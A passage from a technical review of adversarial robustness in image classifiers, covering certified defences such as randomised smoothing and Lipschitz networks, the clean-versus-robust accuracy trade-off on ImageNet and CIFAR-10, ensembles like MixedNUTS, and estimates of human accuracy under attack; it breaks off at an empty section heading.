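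Attacks that no norm describes well are a harder test. Croce and Hein ran eight of them on CIFAR-10 networks, including small patches, picture frames, artificial fog and elastic distortion. A network trained against L-infinity attacks classified 2.0 percent of images correctly under all eight, and one trained with their combined method classified 15.9 percent correctly.

### Proof by majority vote

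All of these L2 scores are upper bounds, and a better attack could lower them. *Randomised smoothing* gives a lower bound that holds against any attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) made it practical for ImageNet.

The method turns any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier. To label a photograph, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise added to each colour value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

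The proof works because a small perturbation barely changes a large cloud of noise. Adding δ to the photograph shifts the centre of the cloud by the length of δ. If that length is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the distribution of noisy images given to f is nearly the same. For any f, the vote can therefore change only slightly.

Let p be the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the worst case, a perturbation δ lowers that probability to

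Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

The label keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, which gives the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "tabby cat". The true p could be slightly below 0.99, so the method uses a statistical lower bound, here 0.989 with 99.9 percent confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 could reduce the vote for "tabby cat" to about 61 percent at worst.

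With σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical L2 length of 0.5 × √150,528, or 194, about 170 times the certified radius. An ordinary network can't recognise much in such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on photographs with noise added.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, so R can't exceed 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 2 therefore requires σ above 0.52, and more noise makes the photographs harder to classify.

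### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues tested a smoothed ResNet-50 on 500 validation images. An image counts towards certified accuracy at a given radius if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly and its certified radius is at least that large.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the figures without training a new network. It put a diffusion model in front of an existing classifier. The diffusion model removes most of the noise from each copy in a single step, and the classifier then labels the nearly clean image. This resembles diffusion purification, whose apparent robustness may come from weak attacks, but here the result doesn't depend on any attack because the vote over noisy copies supplies a proof.

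In the table, clean accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy at the noise level used for that radius.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, certified | Cohen and colleagues, clean | Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, certified | Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 | 71.1 | 82.8 |
| 1 | 37 | 57 | 54.3 | 77.1 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 57 | 38.1 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 19 | 44 | 29.5 | 60.0 |
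| 3 | 12 | 44 | 13.1 | 60.0 |

Denoising added 22 points at radius 0.5 but only about 1 at radius 3. With 500 images, the margin of error on Cohen and colleagues' 12 percent is almost 3 points, so the two methods are indistinguishable at radius 3. The gain probably shrinks because heavy noise destroys detail that a diffusion model can't reliably recover.

Later work improved certified accuracy at medium radii. DiffSmooth, a 2023 method that also denoises with a diffusion model, reaches 53.0 percent at radius 1.5. After denoising, it adds a second, smaller round of noise and takes a vote over the results.

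A smoothed classifier is slow because it has to run the network thousands of times to certify one image. It is also ineligible for RobustBench, since its output is random.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another kind of proof limits how fast a network's output can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

If L bounds the change in the logits under the L2 norm, a perturbation δ can narrow the gap between two logits by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. An image whose correct class leads by m is then safe up to a radius of

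m / (√2 · L)

With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 is enough for a radius of 0.14. The certificate needs one run of the network and no noise or statistics.

Keeping the bound on L small is difficult in a deep network. The usual bound multiplies the constants of successive layers, so constants slightly above 1 compound. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) give the example of GELU in *LIPSHIFT*. GELU is a common activation function with a constant of about 1.12, and a chain of 28 of them would multiply the bound by 24, even if no other layer increased it.

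Their solution is a transformer-like network made of parts with Lipschitz constants close to 1. They replace GELU with a function that only sorts pairs of values, and use a normalisation layer that subtracts the average without dividing by the spread. They also replace ordinary attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, with a step that shifts some features to neighbouring positions so that image regions can exchange information.

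Researchers usually test these networks at L2 radius 36/255, or about 0.14. The table shows results from Menon and colleagues' comparison on Tiny ImageNet, which has smaller images and 200 classes.

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, L2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | transformer | 36.3 | 2.3 |
| LipShiFT | transformer-like | 36.2 | 28.1 |
| LiResNet | convolutional | 46.7 | 33.6 |
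| CHORD LiResNet | convolutional | 48.4 | 37.0 |

LipShiFT improves greatly on the earlier transformer but remains behind the convolutional networks. Its certified radii may also be too large, because Menon and colleagues reduce the computed constant to allow for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Common software turns dropout off at test time without shrinking the network's output, and the reduction would be wrong in that case.

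On the full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' LiResNet, a Lipschitz network, reached a certified accuracy of 35.0 percent at a radius of 36/255 in 2023, with a clean accuracy of 45.6 percent. Smoothing certifies twice as many images at a radius three and a half times as large, but Lipschitz networks are faster and their proofs carry no chance of sampling error.

### Certified and attacked accuracy at the same radius

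At radii 2 and 3, both kinds of figure exist.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 (Cohen and colleagues), 29.5 (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues) | 40.5 (L2-trained ResNet-50), 56.3 (ViT-B with stem), 70.4 (ViT-g) |
| 3 | 12 (Cohen and colleagues), 13.1 (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues) | 28.3 (L2-trained ResNet-50) |

The two numbers in the first row, 29.5 and 70.4 percent, are not lower and upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, because they describe different classifiers. The proven 29.5 percent is for a smoothed classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each photograph. The 70.4 percent, measured under attack, is for a ViT-g that classifies each photograph once.

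The ViT-g has no certificate, so from these results its true robust accuracy at radius 2 could be anywhere from 0 to 70.4 percent. For the smoothed classifier by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, it is between 29.5 percent and the clean accuracy of 60.0 percent. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which classifier is more robust.

The ViT-g is probably well ahead, because certified accuracy is usually further from true robust accuracy than accuracy under strong attacks is. The smoothing formula assumes the worst classifier consistent with the vote. To narrow the interval for one model, researchers would have to attack the smoothed classifier, averaging gradients over many noisy copies of each image.

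### What proofs can say about L-infinity 4/255

An L2 certificate also covers some L-infinity perturbations. By the norm conversion used earlier, dividing the certified L2 radius by √150,528, or about 388, gives a certified L-infinity radius.

An L2 radius of 0.5 converts to an L-infinity radius of a third of 1/255, and an L2 radius of 3 converts to just under 2/255. The 12 percent certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 at an L2 radius of 3 therefore applies at about half the leaderboard's L-infinity radius.

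Certifying robustness at L-infinity 4/255 would take an L2 radius of 6.1. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8, so its certified accuracy at 4/255 is zero. Certifying 6.1 at the same noise level would take more than 10 billion copies, all classified with the same label. More noise would also raise the limit, but at σ = 1 the standard deviation already equals the full range from black to white, and the ResNet-50 classifies only 44 percent of the photographs correctly.

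*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proved that, whatever noise is used, the L-infinity radius certifiable from votes alone shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of colour values. Methods that trace L-infinity bounds through a network layer by layer avoid this limit, but the 2026 distillation study reached only Tiny ImageNet, at a radius of 1/255.

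## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

On average, the ImageNet models on RobustBench label 73.1 percent of unmodified photographs correctly. Classifiers of the same architecture trained without any defence score 8.5 points higher, and the best undefended classifier scores 17.9 points higher. Bunzel calculated both gaps in *VanillaBench*, which compares 186 leaderboard entries with undefended models.

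Neither gap is due to robustness alone. The best ordinary model also differs from the robust ones in design and training data, and two models with the same architecture may have been trained very differently. Adversarial training usually lowers a network's clean accuracy, yet between 2019 and 2024 the clean accuracy of the record-holding models rose from 62.6 to 83.9 percent as their robust accuracy rose from 29.2 to 71.0 percent.

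### Robust models against ordinary ones

Bunzel took most of the ordinary scores from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. Its ImageNet list has 105 entries, from 38.1 to 91.0 percent. The table shows how many percentage points the robust models fall short. The ten most robust models average 77.94 percent clean accuracy.

| Ordinary reference | Accuracy of the reference | Mean gap, all 30 models | Mean gap, ten most robust |
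|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 91.0 | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| Median of the ten best | 89.9 | 16.7 | 11.9 |
| Median of all entries | 82.6 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Same architecture | varies, median 83.1 | 8.5 | not reported |

The gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best ordinary model has narrowed, from 25.0 points for the robust model from 2019 to an average of 13.7 points for those from 2024.

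Some of Bunzel's choices make the loss of clean accuracy look larger, and others make it look smaller. The 91.0 percent is the score of CoCa, a 2022 model trained on huge collections of web images and captions. Bunzel also calculated gaps to models trained without extra data. That group should exclude CoCa, but its best score is the same 91.0 percent. The filter relies on a Papers with Code label that Bunzel admits is imperfect. The "no extra data" gap to the best model is therefore probably too large.

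The architecture-matched gap may be too small. For many networks, Bunzel used the original weights from torchvision, a standard software library, instead of newer weights from an improved training recipe. The original weights are a reasonable comparison for a robust ResNet-50 from 2019. But the robust Swin transformers and ConvNeXts of 2023 were trained for a long time with heavy augmentation, and their ordinary counterparts might also do better with the latest methods. Some of the matches are also inexact. Bunzel counts all 30 as direct, although some of the networks have a modified input layer and one entry combines two networks.

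*VanillaBench* also names the MeanSparse Swin-L as the most robust ImageNet model, using its score from before the correction. This hardly affects the estimated loss of clean accuracy, because the model that now leads the list gets 78.62 percent on clean images, almost the same as the MeanSparse Swin-L's 78.80 percent.

### The model that beats its baseline

One of the 30 models has a clean accuracy 0.39 points higher than its architecture-matched baseline. Bunzel does not name it, but it is almost certainly the ordinary, non-robust ResNet-50 that Croce and colleagues include for reference in the last row of their table, with a clean accuracy of 76.52 percent.

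The figures are consistent with Bunzel having counted the ordinary ResNet-50 among the 30 models. Bunzel's largest architecture-matched gap is 20.51 points, which must belong to Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50, at 55.62 percent, if the ResNet-50 baseline is 76.13 percent. The ordinary ResNet-50 then exceeds that baseline by exactly 0.39 points. All 30 rows average 73.12 percent, the mean that Bunzel reports, while the 29 robust ones average 73.01 percent.

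On this reading, no robust ImageNet model on the list matches the clean accuracy of its ordinary counterpart. The mean gap between models of the same architecture is 8.5 points, or 8.8 without the ordinary ResNet-50.

That row also allows a cleaner comparison, because Croce and colleagues tested every ResNet-50 on the same 5,000 photographs.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Loss in clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
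|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.52 | | 0.00 |
| Salman and colleagues | 64.02 | 12.50 | 34.96 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 62.56 | 13.96 | 29.22 |
| Wong and colleagues | 55.62 | 20.90 | 26.24 |

Every robust version loses at least 12 points of clean accuracy. But the version that loses the least is also the most robust, so losing more clean accuracy does not necessarily make a version more robust.

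### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Why should robustness cost anything? Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier has to work it out from d + 1 numbers:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
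- Each of the other d numbers comes from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51 percent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on that average because it is more accurate than x₁, which is right only 95 percent of the time.

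An L-infinity attacker who can change every number by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift all the weak features towards the wrong label. This changes the mean of their average to −0.03·y, and a classifier that relies on that average is then right only 0.1 percent of the time. The attacker can only move x₁ from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone keeps its 95 percent accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict affects every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

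robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can have at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent clean accuracy at most 76 percent.

The 19 percent follows from a count over 100 typical cases. In five of them x₁ is wrong, and only the weak features indicate the right label. A classifier that makes one mistake in 100 must get at least four of those five right, so it has to follow the weak features over x₁ at least four times out of five. Under attack, the other 95 cases look just like those five, because x₁ and the weak features disagree in the same way. If the classifier again follows the weak features four times out of five, it gets only a fifth of the 95 right, which is 19.

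More training data would not help here, because the limit is a property of the problem itself. Photographs may or may not share that property. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and links it to features that help predict the label but change easily under small perturbations.

### Mistakes and near-mistakes

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's failures under attack into two parts:

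robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but that a permitted perturbation can push across its decision boundary.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which reducing natural error increases boundary error. Inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100 percent. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a natural error of 50 percent and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50 percent.

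Applied to the ImageNet scores, the formula gives these percentages. MixedNUTS is the leaderboard entry that combines two networks.

| Model | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 76.5 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | 37.4 | 33.3 | 70.8 |
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 21.1 | 19.4 | 40.4 |
| MixedNUTS | 18.5 | 23.0 | 41.5 |
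| ViT-g, Wang and colleagues | 16.1 | 12.9 | 29.0 |

The robust ResNet-50 has a higher natural error than the ordinary one but less than half its boundary error, as expected from the trade-off. The ViT-g's natural and boundary errors are both more than 20 points lower than the robust ResNet-50's.

Zhang and colleagues used the split to design TRADES, a training method with an adjustable balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Its loss has one term for mistakes on the original image and another for disagreement between the outputs for the original and perturbed images. Giving more weight to the second term pushes the decision boundary away from the training images and usually lowers clean accuracy.

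### Could a classifier have both?

The stripes example works because the two classes lie close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes of real photographs are also this close. They used Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of the ImageNet classes, and measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance was 0.180, more than 11 times the leaderboard's radius of 4/255.

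With classes this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier must exist. One example is a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered photograph is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.18 from any other. After a perturbation smaller than 0.09, or about 23/255, it is still less than 0.09 from its own class and more than 0.09 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

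The proof assumes that the classifier has access to the position of every image in every class, including test images, so it is little evidence of what a network can learn from a limited number of examples. Separation in pixel values is also a weak condition, because L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any one pixel value, and two photographs of the same dog can easily differ by 0.18 somewhere. Yang and colleagues did not measure all 1,000 classes either, where similar dog breeds and photographs of several objects make the labels less certain.

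The result from Yang and colleagues rules out one explanation for the trade-off on these images, that the classes overlap within the attack radius. They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent and blame current training methods. In their earlier paper, Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfect classifier might exist for a real dataset, so the two groups disagree less than it seems. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that even then, networks may rely on fragile features for their high accuracy and lose some of it when adversarial training removes those features.

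Some experiments support the view that training methods are to blame for the loss of clean accuracy. To reduce overfitting, Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES on a dataset of house numbers. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85 to 94.10 percent, and robust accuracy under ten rounds of PGD rose from 54.37 to 62.41 percent. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66 percent clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy between the ordinary and TRADES networks shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points.

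A shortage of training data may also explain the loss of clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) finds that the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary training shrinks as the training set grows. The extra images do not need human labels, because in robust self-training an ordinary model labels them first. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this method removes the trade-off in the simple case of linear regression without noise.

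Results from Tsipras and colleagues seem to contradict this. With very few training images, adversarial training sometimes *improved* clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, and it lowered clean accuracy only as they added more images. The two findings could both be right, since the 2020 paper describes earlier theoretical work in which, for small perturbations, the gap first widens and then closes as data increase.

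*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) suggests why robust learning needs more data. In one experiment with CIFAR-10 data, an ordinary network reached 86 percent test accuracy, but robust training on the same images reached only 35 percent robust accuracy. According to the paper, the features that work on new images can be too small for a robust classifier to use, while larger features fit the training images but don't work on new ones. These small features resemble the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example, but here a larger dataset might reveal better features.

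The most recent theory limits the cost for classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary. For problems with two classes, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that the boundary of the best robust classifier stays close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. This doesn't contradict the example by Tsipras and colleagues, because ε there is not small; it is large enough for the attacker to reverse all the weak features.

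The theorem limits how far the boundary moves but doesn't limit how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier loses. For a finite training set, the number of images it requires also grows like 1/ε raised to between 1.5 and 3 times the number of input values. For ImageNet at 4/255, the required number of images would have more than 400,000 digits. The result weakens the case that robustness must, in principle, greatly reduce accuracy, but it can't explain how much accuracy networks lose when they are trained for robustness on 1.28 million photographs.

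### Why both accuracies rose

For a given network and set of training images, clean accuracy trades off against robust accuracy. The best achievable pairs of the two scores form a frontier. Changing the strength of adversarial training moves the network along this frontier, so one score rises as the other falls. A better architecture, a better training recipe or more data can move the frontier outwards, and then both scores can rise.

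Yang and colleagues' tests of TRADES on Restricted ImageNet show a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. They used a perturbation radius of 0.005, about a third of the leaderboard's, and PGD with ten steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.47 | 7.89 |
| TRADES, robustness weight 1 | 92.27 | 79.90 |
| TRADES, robustness weight 3 | 90.75 | 82.28 |
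| TRADES, robustness weight 6 | 88.92 | 82.13 |

The first 72 points of robust accuracy lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points. The next 2.4 points lowered it by another 1.5, and increasing the weight again reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness. The total loss on this easier task is far smaller than the 12.5 points a ResNet-50 loses on the full ImageNet at a larger radius.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned AdvXL's small ViT-B/16 against stronger attacks, robust accuracy rose about as much as clean accuracy fell. Stronger attacks during pre-training lowered clean accuracy from 73.0 to 71.8 percent without making the network more robust.

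The models in the record differ in network, recipe and training set, so comparing them mostly shows how the best results have improved. AdvXL's ViT-g has a clean accuracy 7.4 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's. Adversarial training may still have lowered the ViT-g's clean accuracy, because an ordinary network of the same design, trained on the same data, would probably have scored higher.

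### Mixing an accurate and a robust network

Another way to lose less clean accuracy is to combine an accurate network with a robust one. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this without training either network further. On ImageNet, it pairs an ordinary ConvNeXtV2-L with a robust Swin-L.

The method relies on a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks under attack are often wrong with near-total confidence. MixedNUTS therefore ignores how confident the accurate network is and gives its chosen class a probability of 1. It then averages the two networks' probabilities:

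mixed probability = (1 − α) · accurate network + α · robust network

Let a be the accurate network's choice, r the robust network's choice, and h the robust network's probabilities. If the two disagree, the robust network prevails only when

h(r) − h(a) > (1 − α) / α

With α = 0.8, the robust network overrides the accurate one only if it gives its own choice a probability more than 0.25 higher than it gives the accurate network's choice. Suppose the accurate network correctly labels an unaltered photograph "husky", while the robust one gives "wolf" 0.35 and "husky" 0.30. The difference is only 0.05, so the answer is "husky". If an attack makes the accurate network choose "toaster", while the robust one gives "husky" 0.60 and "toaster" 0.01, the difference is 0.59 and the answer is again "husky". If α were below one half, the threshold would exceed 1 and the robust network could never override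 the accurate one.

Before mixing, MixedNUTS also applies a nonlinear function with three adjustable parameters to the robust network's logits. The function widens the difference between confident and unconfident predictions, which makes it easier to tell when to trust the robust network.

MixedNUTS has 81.48 percent clean accuracy and 58.50 percent robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 78.92 and 59.56 percent for Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. It correctly classifies 128 more of the 5,000 images without an attack and 53 fewer under attack. The trade-off was even better on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points in clean accuracy and lost 0.87 points in robust accuracy.

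MixedNUTS has the highest clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models on the list, 1.02 points below the median ordinary model trained without extra data. Bunzel attributes this gap, the smallest, to a ConvNeXt-B by Singh and colleagues, but only MixedNUTS's score matches it. MixedNUTS combines an accurate network with a robust one, so users have to run two networks for every image. The accurate network's pre-training on ImageNet-21K may account for some of the gain in clean accuracy.

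MixedNUTS has 2.6 points less natural error than the Swin-L but 3.6 points more boundary error. It classifies more clean images correctly because its accurate network can override its robust one, but an attacker can exploit the same rule.

### The cost at AdvXL's scale

AdvXL's ViT-g is 7.1 points below CoCa in clean accuracy and 1.3 points above the median ordinary model. Neither comparison isolates the clean accuracy lost to robustness, because CoCa was trained on different data with a different method, and the median comes from a list of very varied models. A proper baseline would be an ordinary ViT-g pre-trained on DataComp-1B and fine-tuned on ImageNet in the same way. Wang and colleagues report no such network, so we can't tell from their results whether this loss shrinks with scale or whether ordinary networks gain just as much.

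Even without that baseline, the gap to the best available ordinary model matters to anyone choosing between them. Yang and colleagues point out that practical systems mostly see natural images and rarely meet an attacker, so a large loss of clean accuracy could persuade designers to give up on robustness. A simple calculation gives the share of attacked images, q, at which a robust model makes as few mistakes as an ordinary one with no robustness:

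q = clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + robust accuracy gained)

Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes overall than the standard version only if attackers alter more than 26 percent of the images, calculated as 12.5 / (12.5 + 35.0). For AdvXL's ViT-g compared with CoCa, the threshold is 9 percent, assuming that CoCa has no robustness. MixedNUTS makes fewer mistakes than the Swin-L until attackers alter about 71 percent of the images.

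These thresholds apply when all mistakes are equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the ViT-g's threshold falls from 9 percent to about 1 percent.

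## How far are the best models from human robustness?

The exact gap is unknown because there appears to be no published study in which people label ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255. Researchers usually assume that people lose almost no accuracy at this radius. If they are right, AdvXL's record of 71 percent is well below human performance. The gap would be less than 29 points, because many ImageNet photographs are mislabeled or fit several classes, and even a person who knew all 1,000 classes would not reach 100 percent.

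### Why people should lose almost nothing at 4/255

Human robustness is assumed in the benchmark rather than measured. The reasoning is that such small changes, at most 1.6 percent of the range from black to white, do not change a photograph's true label.

Early experiments made this seem safe. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), researchers showed people handwritten digits altered by an attack. When the distortion was below about 14 percent, people recognised 95 percent of the samples as digits and named 90 percent of them correctly, only slightly worse than with unaltered digits.

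Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people can see perturbations at the radii that benchmarks use. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds, 224 pixels wide, in five versions: unaltered, and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they noticed those at 4/255 most of the time and those at 8/255 more than 80 percent of the time.

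Changes of 4/255 are therefore sometimes visible, although the test made them easier to spot than in ordinary use. Participants had seen examples of perturbed images beforehand, they saw several versions of the same photograph, and four out of five pictures were perturbed. People can also notice a perturbation without being misled by it, as when they see faint grain in a photograph of a hummingbird but still recognise the bird.

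In the closest experiment on ImageNet, people judged a network's answers instead of giving their own. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-101 on validation photographs from 20 classes. The attack took at most ten steps of 0.001, or about 2.6 brightness steps in total if colour values run from 0 to 1. It cut the network's accuracy from 77.31 to 7.96 percent. Five workers then saw each attacked photograph with the network's new label and judged whether that label was relevant.

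For 22.01 percent of the successful attacks, at least four of the five workers accepted the "wrong" label. The workers were not necessarily fooled, because many photographs contain something that supports a second label, and an attack can succeed by moving the network from one reasonable answer to another. In one example, the attack changed the network's answer from "jeep" to "ambulance" by exploiting a red cross in the photograph. Stock and Cisse did not ask the workers to name the object, so their experiment did not measure human accuracy under attack.

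### Why 100 percent is the wrong ceiling

People make mistakes on unaltered ImageNet photographs too. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people who had practised on the 1,000 classes and could give five guesses per image. One had an error rate of 5.1 percent on 1,500 images, and the other 12.0 percent on 258. The researchers concluded that a person needs a lot of training to do well.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues ran a more careful, year-long comparison of people and models. Trained people first recorded every label that fitted each of 40,000 images from ImageNet and the newer ImageNet-V2. Five people then classified images using all 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label. Only the latest models from 2020 equalled the best of the five. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, people were still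 4 points more accurate than the best model on ImageNet and about 10 points more accurate on ImageNet-V2.

The best models have since improved, passing 97 percent by this more forgiving measure, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). Expert reviewers went through the answers still counted as mistakes and judged nearly half of them correct, but 40 percent were obviously wrong to a person.

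The ImageNet record uses a stricter measure that accepts only one label per photograph. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that Shankar and colleagues found more than one valid label for roughly 20 percent of the 20,000 validation images they had re-annotated. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse, which are all ImageNet classes, but only one of them is counted as correct.

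Some ImageNet labels are wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had five people assess each label that might fit a validation image, then combined their votes with a statistical method. This process rejected every proposed label for 3,163 of the 50,000 images (6.3 percent) and kept a total of 57,553 labels for the other 46,837.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives a similar figure. Its software flagged validation images whose labels looked suspicious. Experts reviewed a sample of flagged and unflagged images, comparing the dataset's label for each with a model's most likely alternative.

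| Experts' verdict, in percent | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's label is right | 58.7 | 84.0 |
| Both labels are right | 13.1 | 9.1 |
| Only the alternative is right | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| Neither is right | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Even among images that the software considered safe, experts rejected 6.9 percent of the labels.

These audits allow a rough estimate of the human ceiling. A viewer who recognises everything in every photograph would still have to guess which valid label the dataset uses. If 7 percent of labels are wrong and another 9 percent of photographs have two valid labels, this viewer would score about 88.5 percent (100 − 7 − 4.5). If 20 percent have two valid labels, the score would be 83 percent. AdvXL's record is about 12 to 18 points lower, assuming perturbations of 4/255 don't reduce the viewer's accuracy.

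Real people could score above or below that range. They often name the most prominent object, which is more likely to be the official label, but few can tell 120 breeds of dog apart. A network can also exceed the range, because it learns during training which label the annotators tended to choose. The best ordinary model scores 91.0 percent.

Ambiguous photographs also affect the robustness score because an attack can succeed by moving a network from one right answer to another, such as from "keyboard" to "monitor" on a photograph that shows both. If scoring accepted all valid labels, an attack would succeed only by producing a wrong answer. Stock and Cisse's 22 percent suggests that this could matter, but they tested an ordinary network, and the share may differ for robust ones.

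### A human test on attacked CIFAR-10 images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reports the most direct human test of a robustness benchmark, which used CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent. It misclassified the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, either from the start or after AutoAttack altered them.

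Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each image and marked their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the original version. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

Everyone did much worse on the attacked images. Average human accuracy was 25 percent lower than on the originals, and each person's accuracy dropped by at least 21 percent. People labelled about 64 percent of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44 percent correctly. Assuming that people would have been right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set is

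(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46 percent

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for attacked images that no longer showed their labelled class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7 percent of the test set, were invalid. In 39 percent of the invalid images, the attack had made the object look like a different one, such as a horse that looked like a dog, and most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. The other 61 percent had become too confusing to identify.

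Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 percent (7,371 out of 9,273) and the human estimate from 90.46 to 96.46 percent, so the gap between them stays at about 17 percentage points.

The scaling laws in the same study predict that networks will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited training data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues regard the match with human performance as evidence that invalid images cause the plateau. The match could also be a coincidence, since the network figure is extrapolated from a curve and the human figure comes from only three colleagues. They estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use.

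The 90 percent figure has other weaknesses. The three people knew the dataset and the purpose of the test. They also labelled each original after its attacked version, so they may have benefited from practice. More importantly, the attack targeted the network, not the people. Bartoldson and colleagues say their figures don't represent how people would perform if attacked directly.

Attacks on ImageNet probably produce fewer invalid images than attacks on CIFAR-10, because the radius is half as large and the photographs are much bigger. An animal that covers a few hundred pixels in a CIFAR-10 image covers many thousands in an ImageNet photograph, where its fur, eyes and outline are clearly visible. At that resolution, changes of four brightness steps can hardly turn a horse into a dog.

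However, ImageNet's similar classes make the task harder. A small change might make one dog breed look like another, at least to someone who was already unsure. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how large the problem is on other benchmarks. A direct test would not need many images, because attacks cause AdvXL's ViT-g to misclassify about 645 of the 5,000 test photographs that it would otherwise get right, a quarter of the number that the three colleagues labelled.

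### When attacks do mislead people

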